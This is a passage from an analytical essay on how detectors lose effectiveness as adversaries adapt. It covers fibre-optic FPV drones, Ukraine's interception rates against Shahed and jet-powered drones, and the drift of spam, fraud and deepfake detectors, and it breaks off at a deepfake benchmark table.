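Both sides had put great effort into jamming by then, and according to RBC-Ukraine, Russia turned to cables because jamming had made its radio drones less effective. A cable makes a drone heavier and slower, so using one would make much less sense if nobody were jamming. This is good evidence of adaptation, but mostly to jammers rather than to radio detectors.

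Ukrainian forces withdrew from Kursk in March 2025. Sutea (2026) reports in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that they had lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia, an unprecedented ratio, and attributes part of this to fibre-optic drones. But the Ukrainian force depended on a single supply road, which would have been a good target for almost any weapon.

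After Kursk, the drones spread along the whole front. In *20% to 70%*, Vivdych (2026) reported that by September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. This figure covers one Ukrainian force and describes what Russian detectors face. The only estimate for the entire front, from Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), is much lower. The table compares both figures with estimates from individual units and from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch.

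| Date | Drones counted | Fibre-optic share | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Those of one Azov battalion | Under 5% | Its commander, to Altman |
| July 2025 | Russian FPV drones | 15–20% | Unmanned Systems Forces, to RBC-Ukraine |
| October 2025 | Russian sorties in part of the Kharkiv sector | 20–30% | A platoon commander, to UNITED24 Media |
| October 2025 | Russian drones near Kostiantynivka | Half or slightly less | A brigade's press officer, to UNITED24 Media |
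| January 2026 | All drones along the front | At most 15% | An analyst at the 69th centre, to Ukrainska Pravda |
| September 2026 | Those of Ukraine's National Guard | 70% | Vivdych |

The apparent fall from about half to 15% over the winter of 2025–26 compares Russian drones in one hard-fought sector with all drones on the entire front, so these figures do not form a time series. Supply was also uneven. Yas's battalion used few fibre-optic drones because good ones had a waiting list of two to three months.

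Ukraine's defence ministry delivered 92% as many fibre-optic drones in less than four months of 2026 as in the whole previous year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. That is almost three times the previous year's pace.

The mixture formula shows how such a change could affect a radio detector. Suppose a Russian receiver detects 95% of radio-controlled drones and no fibre-optic ones. If a fifth of the National Guard's drones are fibre-optic, the receiver detects 76% of the Guard's drones, and if 70% are, it detects 28.5%. It still detects 95% of the radio-controlled drones, and its operator sees only that alarms have become less frequent. Control by cable hides a drone from all radio detectors, while Gazit and colleagues needed a carefully designed signal to hide one drone from a radio detector in an office.

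### What the cable costs the attacker

The spool is heavy. One early Ukrainian coil with 10 kilometres of fibre weighed about 2.3 kilograms, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Demonstrate Fiber-Optic Drone Control Systems*. To carry the spool, a drone needs either a larger frame and stronger motors or a smaller warhead, and it becomes slower and easier to shoot down. Crews also need extra training, and one soldier complained in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* about how long the drones take to prepare.

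The fibre can also snap. After nearly 1,000 uses, the Knyaz Vandal's manufacturer claimed one or two breaks per ten launches. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a report for the US Army's lessons-learned centre, found that the fibre tangled less than expected, even in forests, but that drones were more likely to snag or break it when they circled an object. Ukrainian crews had more trouble with early drones, which they had to assemble from separately supplied parts. Many of these drones crashed for no obvious reason.

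Yas estimated that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50% chance of hitting its target, and that one with a 10-kilometre range cost about $1,200. As a rough comparison using older prices, if an ordinary FPV drone costs $300 and gets through 30% of the time, each success costs $1,000, compared with $2,400 for the fibre-optic drone. On these numbers, the cable saves money only where fewer than 12.5% of radio drones get through. At the original price of $3,000 for the spool alone, that figure would have been about 4.5%. The drop in price therefore made the switch worthwhile in many more places, much as a lower cost of evasion does in the threshold example.

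The price comparison leaves out the warhead and the danger to the crew on every launch. Counting them would favour the drone that succeeds more often. The comparison also leaves out targets that a radio drone can hardly reach, such as vehicles parked inside a warehouse, and a tactic described by RBC-Ukraine. Crews can destroy a jammer with a fibre-optic drone and then send in cheaper radio-controlled ones.

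Range used to be the main limit, but it has grown quickly. In the spring of 2025, a Ukrainian team commander said most of the team's spools held 10 kilometres of fibre. By January 2026, 15 to 25 kilometres was typical, and later that year a Ukrainian officer said Russian crews near Kharkiv were using 50-kilometre cables (Gwara Media, *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast*, 2026). Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found reels of up to 100 kilometres for sale in Russia in November 2026. These sales don't show that drones have flown that far, and at the early Ukrainian coil's weight per kilometre, 100 kilometres of fibre would weigh 23 kilograms.

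### Following the cable, and other answers

A drone's fibre-optic cable can lead back to the crew that launched it. In February 2025, soldiers of Ukraine's National Guard followed a web of fibres across a snowy field in the Donetsk region to a Russian crew's hideout and bombed it. dev.ua's *Fiber optic wires on the ground helped Ukrainian military track down* seems to describe the same raid, so the two accounts are probably of a single success.

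By mid-2025 the method had largely stopped working on the busiest parts of the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine found a way to beat Russia's unjammable drones*, because so many old fibres covered the fields that soldiers could no longer tell which ones led to a crew. Axelsson's argument about false alarms applies here too. If one fibre in a hundred leads to an occupied position, a soldier who follows them at random will find no crew 99 times out of 100. Pilots had some reason to move more often, since the fibre glints in sunlight and gives away launch sites. But the clutter came from the number of flights, without anyone needing to scatter fibres on purpose, so detection declined through drift as much as through adaptation.

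Sound can also reveal a drone. A fibre-optic drone is louder than a similar radio-controlled one because its propellers have to lift the spool, but most microphones struggle to pick out a drone beyond about 100 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them with infrared*. The Unmanned Systems Forces put the speed of Russian models at 40 to 50 kilometres an hour, so a drone covers that distance in seven to nine seconds. Arrays of directional microphones can detect drones from farther away. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Розрізняють навіть по звуку* reported on soldiers learning to identify drones by their sound.

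The fibre is hard to see in ordinary light but reflects infrared. Kara Dag, a Ukrainian technology company, proposed sweeping the sky with an infrared laser and watching for reflections with a camera, which could also detect heat from the drone's motors. The system would add microphones and use machine learning to separate faint signals from noise. The proposal included no measured detection rates.

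Radar gives more warning. The Ukrainian drone unit Magyar's Birds told CEPA that its mobile radars detected fibre-optic drones several kilometres away and that interceptor drones then attacked them. A drone flying at 45 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to cover three kilometres. The unit's account describes a defence it built itself, however, and the enemy can locate a radar from its transmissions.

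Russian crews also land drones beside a road and wait, sometimes for hours, for a vehicle to pass. With its motors off, a drone makes no propeller noise, and its still blades don't produce the flutter that helps a radar recognise it. Radio, acoustic and radar sensors all miss it while it waits, though a camera could still see it if somebody knew where to look.

Much of the defence therefore works without early detection. Soldiers hang nets over roads and positions, carry shotguns, and cut the fibre by hand after a drone has passed. The 93rd Brigade's press officer told UNITED24 Media that its troops often go on foot and now travel more by day, because they find it harder to spot and hit a drone at night. Mobile teams of shooters patrol the drones' usual routes, and when Russian pilots notice a team, they tend to fly elsewhere. This protects the patrolled road, but a count of drones there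 would overstate how much the patrols help the front as a whole.

Ukraine also attacked the supply of fibre. In April and May 2025 it struck the only major Russian plant that made fibre for military use, and production stopped for a time. But Russia also buys ready-wound spools from China.

Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, conclude that defenders moved from electronic warfare toward acoustic, thermal and radar detection and toward physically destroying drones. Radio-controlled drones were still the majority in most estimates in 2025, and jamming still worked on many of them, so Kostiuk and colleagues go too far in writing that the fibre-optic drone made the electronic warfare race obsolete in 2024. Braszko judged in August 2025 that the ability to stop fibre-optic drones was "limited at best".

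### Success rates without a count of misses

In September 2025, the 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) credited the corps' electronic warfare with suppressing up to 95% of enemy drones. Two weeks later, one of its officers said that the corps recorded up to 400 FPV attacks a day and that its electronic warfare, air defence and drones together stopped 90–95% of them from reaching their targets, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025).

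The first figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate from that July that 15–20% of Russian FPV drones were fibre-optic. Electronic warfare cannot jam fibre-optic drones, so it could have stopped at most 80–85% of a typical mix. The corps may have faced unusually few of them, "up to 95%" may have described its best days, or the count may have left out many fibre-optic drones.

As with malware, threats that nobody notices are never recorded. If the corps recorded 400 attacks, 30 of which reached their targets, but failed to detect another 100 by fibre-optic drones, half of which reached their targets, the recorded share of attacks stopped would be 92.5% and the true share 84%.

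Reports of individual attacks have the opposite bias, because they mostly describe drones that got through. Sutea found that a disproportionate share of published Russian fibre-optic strikes took place in Kursk, but this finding was based on videos that Russian war bloggers chose to release. Soldiers from two brigades near Toretsk told the Kyiv Independent that vehicle losses rose sharply after more fibre-optic drones appeared, and one said a whole brigade had run out of medical evacuation vehicles within a month. Some of Russia's best drone units had just moved from Kursk to the same part of the front, and their skill may explain part of the losses.

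Case reports like these can establish that a change happened, roughly when, and what the attackers gave up for it. They are also a good way to find threats that a test never included. Calculating a detection rate from them would require knowing how many drones flew, including those that crashed unseen and those used only for surveillance. Neither side has much reason to share its figures, which are the number of launches for the attacker and the number of alarms for the defender.

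### How long a countermeasure lasts

At a 2023 electronic warfare conference covered in Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023), Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force said that a developer who fields one version of a technology has eight weeks to produce the next. Captain Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and entrepreneur, said that whatever he showed the audience would be obsolete within two months. Both spoke from experience and offered no data.

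Later estimates range more widely. In early 2026, CEPA reported that analysts put the cycle at a few weeks. In September of that year, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reported that Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said technology at the front could change within several months. These too are judgements by people close to the war, and they don't all measure the same thing. For example, a device can need an upgrade after eight weeks and still be useful for a year.

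Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimated that Russian changes consistently follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. That measures how quickly one army reacts to the other, and "consistently" is wrong for fibre-optic drones, which Russia fielded in large numbers first. How long Ukraine took to respond depends on which milestone is counted. A Ukrainian company was preparing its first batch by November 2024, three months after the drones appeared in Kursk. In March 2025, a Ukrainian commander estimated that only about one in ten Ukrainian drone units used them effectively. The National Guard's 70% came two years after Kursk.

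The dated cases vary far more in duration than the officers' estimates do. Turning off the DJI signal worked on new drones for about a month. Following fibre-optic cables back to the drone crews worked for a few months on the busiest parts of the front. After more than two years, defenders still have no countermeasure to the fibre-optic drone that works everywhere, though they have made it harder to use.

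The eight-week figure probably fits changes of frequency and software best, because the other side can counter those by retuning equipment it already owns. Retuning doesn't help radio receivers detect a fibre-optic drone, so a defender who has only receivers must buy radars, microphones or cameras, place them along hundreds of kilometres of front, and train people to use them. A Ukrainian drone instructor interviewed by RBC-Ukraine in July 2025 expected fibre-optic drones to vanish within a month if an effective specialised weapon against them appeared, and otherwise to stay for a long time, perhaps forever.

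## Monthly interception figures for long-range drones over Ukraine

Records of long-range drones are better than those of the small drones at the front, because Russia fires them at cities, ports and power stations, where people notice the ones that get through. Ukraine's air force publishes how many drones Russia launched and how many the defenders shot down or suppressed, so analysts can calculate a monthly interception rate. The rate covers the whole defence, so it can fall even if the detectors work as well as before.

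One long series comes from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, a monthly newsletter by the analyst Marcus Welsch. Kyiv Dialogue, a German-Ukrainian dialogue platform, publishes it with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Welsch takes the launch figures from the air force's reports and counts attacks on civilian targets rather than on the front line. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, Welsch (2026) estimates that, because of underreporting, the true interception rates may be higher than the published ones by less than 5%. The Monitor's totals differ by 1.6% from those of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Both probably depend on the same air force reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that those reports are right.

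The table gives the Monitor's figures for selected months. Those marked "about" follow from its other numbers.

| Month | Drones launched | Interception rate | Drones not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | 98% | – |
| September 2025 | about 5,600 | 87% | about 730 |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 |
| November 2025 | 5,444 | 84% | 884 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
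| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 89.0% | 722 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 571 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |

### The decline in 2025

Russia carried out about 56,700 air attacks in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and 96% of them used long-range drones, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*. During 2025, many Shahed-type drones also began to fly above 2,000 metres, out of reach of most of the machine guns that mobile crews fire from trucks.

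Flying higher looks like adaptation, because it gives radar crews much more warning and would make little sense if nobody were shooting from below. The curve of the Earth hides a drone at 100 metres from a ground radar until it is about 41 kilometres away, if nothing else blocks the view. At 2,000 metres, the distance is about 184 kilometres. The interception rate could therefore have fallen while radar detection improved.

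Russia also sent many decoys, mostly of a cheap type called Gerbera. They made up 38% of the long-range drones in November 2025, slightly less than before. The overall interception rate that month was 84%, but the rate for armed drones depends on how many decoys were counted as intercepted. If all of them were, including those that crashed or flew off course, the defenders would have stopped only 74% of the armed drones. If crews had learned to recognise decoys and stopped just 60% of them, the rate for armed drones would have been about 99%.

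The 98% for February 2025 needs the same caution because it probably counts decoys that disappeared from tracking without causing damage as successes. The air force's daily reports listed these decoys separately at the time. If the 98% does include them, part of the later decline could come from a change in how many drones crashed by themselves or strayed because of jamming, rather than from worse shooting.

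Larger raids are a third possible cause. Russia launched more than 500 drones on each of 15 nights in 2025, and a big enough raid should exhaust the crews in its path. But launches peaked at almost 6,300 in July 2025, while the worst month for interception was October, when the interception rate dropped by seven points even though Russia launched 6% fewer drones than in September. Kyiv Dialogue attributed October's damage to a change in Russia's plan of attack, with more missiles and more strikes aimed at the energy system.

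Figures from 2026 are also evidence against overload as the main cause. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII* (2026) reports drone interception rates of 93% to 96% in the major strikes of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July, compared with 90.1% for June as a whole. These rates show that 600 drones in one night were not enough to overwhelm a well-defended city. They don't prove that large raids are easier to stop, because the strikes were aimed mainly at Kyiv, which has some of the country's best defences.

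Besides avoiding the guns, Russian operators gained real-time control of some drones through radio links and, near the front, used modified Shaheds to attack the aircraft and helicopters that hunted drones. These changes overlapped in time, and nobody has separated their effects.

### The acoustic network

Ukraine finds many of these drones by listening for them. Its best-known acoustic network, Sky Fortress, has about 14,000 sensors, each a microphone on a pole with a small processor and a data connection. Software compares the recorded sound with the known sound of drone engines, and when they match, the sensor reports the time and place. The system combines reports from successive sensors into a track and sends it to gun crews, who can drive to a position ahead of the drone. The microphones transmit no radar signal, so they are harder for Russia to find and attack than radars.

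General James Hecker, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, said in 2024 that each sensor in the network cost $400 to $500. At $500 each, 14,000 sensors would cost $7 million, less than the price of two PAC-3 missiles. Hecker also said that Ukraine shot down 80 of 84 drones in one raid with the network's help.

Those 80 interceptions do not amount to a detection rate. The defenders must have detected at least 80 of the drones, but radars or observers may have found some of them first, and crews may have heard the other four, fired and missed. The result of one successful defence is also likely to be better than average. A real detection rate would require counts of the drones that passed within range of working sensors and of the false alarms that trucks, motorcycles and generators set off.

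Each microphone covers less area when drones fly higher. A microphone that can detect an engine 3 kilometres away covers a circle with a radius of almost 3 kilometres against a drone near the ground. Against a drone at 2,000 metres, the radius is √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 kilometres, and the area is 44% smaller. The sound is also fainter on average, because even a drone directly overhead is 2 kilometres away. Extra microphones can fill the gaps if the drone stays within detection range.

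Older Shahed-type drones have a two-stroke piston engine, which makes a regular series of tones much like the propeller tones described earlier. A jet engine makes a more continuous roar with a high whine, so an acoustic classifier trained only on piston engines may not recognise it. Operators can fix this by retraining the classifier on new recordings, as they would retrain a radio detector to recognise a new signal.

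They can do less about the speed. Sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 kilometres. In that time a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves about 440 metres, and a jet at 400 kilometres an hour moves almost a kilometre. The jet also crosses the sensor's range in less than half the time, which leaves the software fewer seconds of sound to analyse. The number of jets the network misses is not public, so it is unclear how much of the decline since June 2026 comes from problems with detection.

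### Interceptor drones and the recovery

The interception rate recovered over the winter and spring. In May 2026, Russia launched 42% more drones than in October 2025, but 41% fewer got past the defence. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, Welsch credits better coordination and interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that ram their targets or explode beside them.

Interceptor drones gave Ukraine a cheap way to hit drones flying too high for machine guns. The Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs about $2,000. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* credits Stings with almost 17% of Ukraine's Shahed kills between 5 and 20 November 2025. Wild Hornets, which has a commercial interest in the figure, puts their success rate against the ordinary Geran-2 at 60% to 90%.

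*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February, and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May. The timing fits the rise in the interception rate well, but Ukraine was also adding private air defence units and improving how its crews worked together, so interceptor drones probably don't explain all of the rise.

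The recovery could have started sooner. Developers had designed another interceptor, the Octopus, in 2024, and serial production was due to start in February 2025, but legal and bureaucratic obstacles delayed it until mid-November. Some of the losses in the autumn of 2025 therefore reflect Ukraine's delay in fielding an existing design rather than an inability to develop one.

Russia responded partly by sending drones elsewhere. Ukraine's air force suspected in June that more Shahed-type drones were going to the front line, where they are harder to intercept. A pro-Kremlin military blogger had already attributed the shift to the falling success of long-range strikes. This displacement affects the Monitor's series, which counts only attacks on civilian targets and so excludes drones aimed at troops. The 90.1% for June covers only the drones that Russia sent at cities and infrastructure. Welsch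 later judged that the drop in launches probably came mainly from factories switching to jet-powered models, so displacement may explain only a small part of it.

### Jet-powered drones and the July figures

The jet-powered models, from the Geran-3 onward, are the most important change of 2026. They fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, which leaves less time to detect and intercept them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). If radar first detects a drone 40 kilometres from a city, defenders have about 13 minutes to stop it if it flies at 180 kilometres an hour and six if it is a jet. An interceptor drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour can catch the slower drone from behind but has to meet the jet head-on.

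According to Welsch, Russia's jets rely on costly engines from China. Russia's willingness to pay for them suggests that slower drones were no longer getting through often enough. But the Geran-4 was first sighted in the summer of 2025, before interceptor drones were flying in large numbers, and serial production began in January 2026, so Russia can't have designed the jet in response to the interceptor drones of spring 2026. Their success better explains how quickly Russia expanded its use of jets that summer.

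Harasym and colleagues count about 350 jets launched in June and 1,500 in July. The mixture formula can turn these counts into an estimate of how well Ukraine stopped them. With 1,500 jets among 4,861 launches, p is 0.309. If the defenders still intercepted other drones at June's overall rate of 90.1%, then:

86.8% = 0.691 × 90.1% + 0.309 × D_new

This gives a D_new of about 79%. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate for the other drones and somewhat less on the number of jets. Ukrainian air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat said that Russia launched five times as many jets in July as in June, which would put the July total at about 1,750.

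| Assumed rate on other drones | Rate on jets, if 1,500 launched | Rate on jets, if 1,750 launched |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 84% | 85% |
| 90.1% | 79% | 81% |
| 92% | 75% | 78% |
| 95% | 68% | 72% |

June's overall interception rate included some jets, so it slightly understates how well the defenders did against other drones. Using both months avoids this problem. If the rates for jets and for other drones stayed the same from June to July and only the mix changed, the two months' figures imply rates of about 91% for other drones and 78% for jets. The 3.3-point drop in the overall rate would then come entirely from the change in mix.

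The calculation combines counts from different sources, which may not cover the same drones. The Monitor excludes drones aimed at the front, while the count of jet-powered drones may include some of them. Welsch also describes Russia's use of jets up to that point as sporadic, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 in a month. Errors in the overall interception rate affect the estimate more. Each percentage point of error in the 86.8% moves the estimate for jets by about 3.2 points, so if the true overall rate were 88%, the estimate for jets would be 83%.

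Ihnat's own figures were much lower. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) reports that on 1 September he put the interception rate at around 60% for jets and 90% to 95% for piston-engine drones. Applied to July's mix with 1,500 jets, those rates would give an overall rate of 81% to 84%, not 86.8%. Ihnat may have been describing August, when Russia launched more than 2,800 jets. The jets may also have changed, since Welsch reports that attacks on the Odesa region in early August used almost only the Geran-4, which flies about three times as fast as the Geran-2.

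The rate for August may have been below 60%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists 1,460 jets, which is at most 52% of 2,800. The figures may differ because Ihnat's rate includes jets that the defenders jammed and the ministry's list does not.

### The partial recovery against jets

The figures for August to November come from other counts, which differ in what they include.

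| Month | Drones counted | All | Jets | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Shaheds in air force reports | 83% | – | – |
| October 2026 | Shahed types, without decoys | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| November 2026 | Night attacks, with decoys | 82% | 73% | 89% |

The August rate comes from Shahed Tracker, a project cited in Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Sep 3-7 2026* (2026). Shahed Tracker's rates for May, June and July were 92%, 90% and 87%, almost the same as the Monitor's. Conflict Intelligence Team says the decline is clearly linked to the falling share of conventional Shaheds. This is very likely right, but Shahed Tracker's figures cannot confirm it because they do not separate jets from other drones.

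The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that 4,859 of 6,473 drones were destroyed that month. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), whose anonymous compiler uses the air force's daily reports. They are less trustworthy because the same compilation shows Ukraine shooting down more missiles than Russia launched, although its drone figures are consistent with one another.

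These figures suggest that Ukraine's interception rate for jet drones rose from around 60% at the end of the summer to 66% in October and perhaps 73% in November. Fighter aircraft helped. Moroziuk (2026), in *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up*, describes the wreckage of a Geran that fighters shot down on its way to the capital. Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, also credits F-16 and Mirage fighters, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones. The rate for the Geran-4, the newest common model, was lower than the 66% for all jet drones, so it was still harder to stop.

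Some news reports that autumn gave higher figures. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported the 84% rate for a single daytime raid, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that some units were stopping around 80%. Both figures are consistent with a monthly rate of 66%, because a record raid and the best units are above average.

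The overall rates in the table cannot measure the recovery because October's 75% leaves out decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) allows a rough correction. The ministry lists 2,688 jet-powered drones, so about 2,170 of the 4,859 Shahed types destroyed should have had propellers. It also lists 4,455 interceptions in a category that combines propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and other decoys, so about 2,280 of these were decoys. Including decoys raises October's overall rate to about 79% if the defenders stopped 89% of them, and to about 82% if they stopped all of them. This increase of four to seven points is larger than the decline from June to July.

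The same change makes the ministry's monthly lists misleading. Its figure for slower drones rose from 2,722 in September to 4,455 in October, but the September category named only Shaheds. Comparing the two gives a 64% increase in successful interceptions, although the number of propeller-driven Shaheds destroyed had probably fallen.

With decoys included, the interception rate for October 2026 was about the same as the 80% of October 2025, but Ukraine's position was worse because at least 1,614 armed drones got through, compared with 1,077 drones of all kinds a year earlier, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same attacks. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) contrasts slow drones, most of which Ukraine stops, with ballistic missiles, which it mostly doesn't. Jet-powered drones need a separate category, since about a third of them got through in October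 2026 and they made up roughly three fifths of the Shahed types launched.

Ukraine's interception rate against the older drones had hardly fallen. Jets made up 44% of launches in the November data, compared with 6% in June. With June's mix of drones, November's interception rates for the two types would have given an overall rate of about 88%. The change in mix could therefore account for about six of the eight points by which the overall rate fell, from 90.1% in June to 82.3% in November.

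### Thinly defended regions and shortages

Russia could also have lowered the interception rate by choosing different targets. Ukraine cannot protect every town as well as Kyiv, so a drone of the same type is more likely to get through where there are fewer crews. The Monitor's finding that dispersed attacks do better than concentrated ones supports this.

A move to weaker regions could lower the interception rate only so far. If three major waves of 600 drones each made up 1,800 of June's launches, and the defenders stopped 94% of them, they stopped about 88% of the rest. Sending every drone at dispersed targets would then have lowered June's rate from 90.1% to about 88%, a fall a little over half as large as July's. Welsch reports that the major waves in July contained significantly fewer drones, so a move to weaker regions could explain a good part of that month's decline. If it did, the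 defenders stopped more jets than the 79% estimate implies.

A shift in attacks toward thinly defended regions cannot plausibly explain the whole decline in 2025. Suppose the interception rate in those regions had always been 80%. A national rate of 98% in February would then mean that at most a tenth of all drones went to those regions, and a national rate of 80% in October would mean that all of them did. Attacks did become more concentrated in certain regions that autumn, but Russia never stopped attacking the others.

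A shortage of interceptors would also lower the interception rate, even if the attacks didn't change. The clearest case is ballistic missiles, which Ukraine stops mainly with scarce Patriot missiles. In three major strikes, the interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 44% on 15 June to 17% on 2 July and 0% on 6 July, while the rate for cruise missiles stayed between 95% and 100%. Kyiv Dialogue's explanation that Ukraine was running out of interceptors is convincing, because crews could evidently still detect and track incoming weapons.

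Adaptation played some part even here. Welsch reports that Russia has made its ballistic missiles dive much more steeply at the end of their flight, which makes them harder to hit. The figures for ballistic missiles are also less certain than those for drones. bne IntelliNews' *Missile War Monitor* notes that the air force did not publish how many ballistic missiles Russia launched on the night of 7 to 8 September, so outsiders could not calculate the interception rate directly.

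Patriot shortages matter much less for drones, because guns and $2,000 interceptors shoot down most of them. Jet-powered drones may be changing this. They require weapons with a longer range and a larger calibre, according to Welsch, and Ukraine has fewer of those. It can then be hard to tell whether a shortage or an adaptation caused a decline in interceptions, since the attacker has switched to a drone that only the scarce weapons can stop. Outside suppliers can also cause a decline that is unrelated to how the drones fly. Euronews reported that restrictions on American satellite services threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

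### Drones that get through and drones that hit

An interception rate does not show what happens to the drones that escape interception. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that fewer than 10% of Shahed-type drones hit their targets. The Monitor's counts of locations struck allow a similar calculation for later months.

| Month | Not intercepted, per 100 launched | Locations hit, per 100 launched |
|---|---|---|
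| October 2025 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| April 2026 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| May 2026 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| June 2026 | 9.9 | 8.4 |

By this measure, Russia's drones did about twice as well in October 2025 as the upper limit of the CSIS estimate, but they were back below that limit by spring 2026. The comparison is rough because several drones can strike one location and a drone can hit something other than its target.

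The two measures usually move together, but not by the same amount. Between May and June, the interception rate fell 1.4 points, while the number of locations hit per 100 launches rose by more than a third. Russia launched 23% fewer drones but hit 27 more locations. Welsch had suggested in May that the drones became less accurate as Russia launched more of them. The June figures are consistent with this, but two months are not much evidence.

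Counting every drone that gets past the defence as a hit can exaggerate a setback. At July's lower interception rate, 160 more drones got through than would have at June's rate (3.3% of 4,861). Welsch treats these as 160 additional hits on infrastructure, but if they had missed as often as the drones that got through in June, they would have hit about 136 locations.

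## Detectors of spam, fraud, synthetic media and machine-written text in use

Operators of civilian detectors learn about misses less reliably than Ukraine's air defenders do. Mail users report some of the spam in their inboxes, and cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. But a good deepfake (a video, sound recording or image that AI has generated or altered to deceive) or an AI-written essay may never raise suspicion. Detectors' performance has varied widely across these four fields, and some of the worst declines had little to do with evasion.

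### Spam filters

Email filters are the oldest of these detectors, but mail providers rarely publish data that outsiders could check, so researchers mostly use archived mail. Brückner and Scheffer, for example, tested filters on messages collected over several years. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, studied how changes in spam degrade machine-learning filters. They expect phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money, to keep changing because it is often the first step in a malware attack and malware evolves quickly.

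A provider's own figures leave out spam that nobody reports, so they overstate the share of spam the filter blocks. Users also report newsletters they signed up for, so some of the spam labels are wrong.

### Payment fraud

Fraud teams get better labels than mail providers, but they wait longer for them. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can reverse it through a chargeback, and the fraud team also learns what its model missed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes how the payment company Stripe uses disputes as a sign that a model is getting worse, and notes that such signals can take 120 days or more to arrive.

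*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses production data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where fraudsters adapt before the labels are complete and a short burst of attacks can cause losses before anyone retrains the model. In the system Tan, Ma and Zhang propose, one language model scores payments and another analyses confirmed errors and proposes new rules, which a fixed program then checks. The system detected an emerging burst of fraud and scored higher than a conventional model that was retrained periodically, but they claim only "higher point estimates", so chance could explain the lead.

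*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested isolation forests, which flag unusual payments without learning from labelled fraud, in four successive periods. The F1 score of a model that was never updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models did 6% to 10% better, but they also declined, the best of them from 0.30 to 0.22. The model trained on the last period had the best average precision in all four periods, including the three before it, so more recent data cannot be the only reason it did better.

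The steepest drop came when the share of fraudulent payments fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers precision by itself, but if the static model started with equal precision and detection rate, this change would lower its F1 only from 0.27 to about 0.26. The rest of the drop must come from changes in how fraudsters or honest customers behaved, and the test cannot separate the two.

Some operators report improvements. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system used in online retail that combines several fraud indicators. The system keeps adjusting the weight of each indicator as fraudsters change tactics, and older evidence gradually counts for less. The developers' plot shows visibly lower losses after they introduced the system. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because fraud might have fallen for some other reason.

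A company can count only the losses that someone discovers. A payment that the model blocks never leads to a chargeback, so the company may never find out whether it was fraudulent. When a fraudster moves to another retailer, the first retailer no longer records the losses they cause. *FraudFox* mentions that a business may decide to investigate more or fewer cases from one month to the next, which could change the amount of recorded fraud even if fraudsters did nothing differently.

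### Deepfakes from test sets and from circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service for checking suspicious media. The table compares AUROC scores on this collection with scores on the academic test sets that the detectors' developers had used. The first two score columns are averages over three open-source detectors for each kind of media.

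| Media | Academic test sets | Circulating media | Best open-source detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
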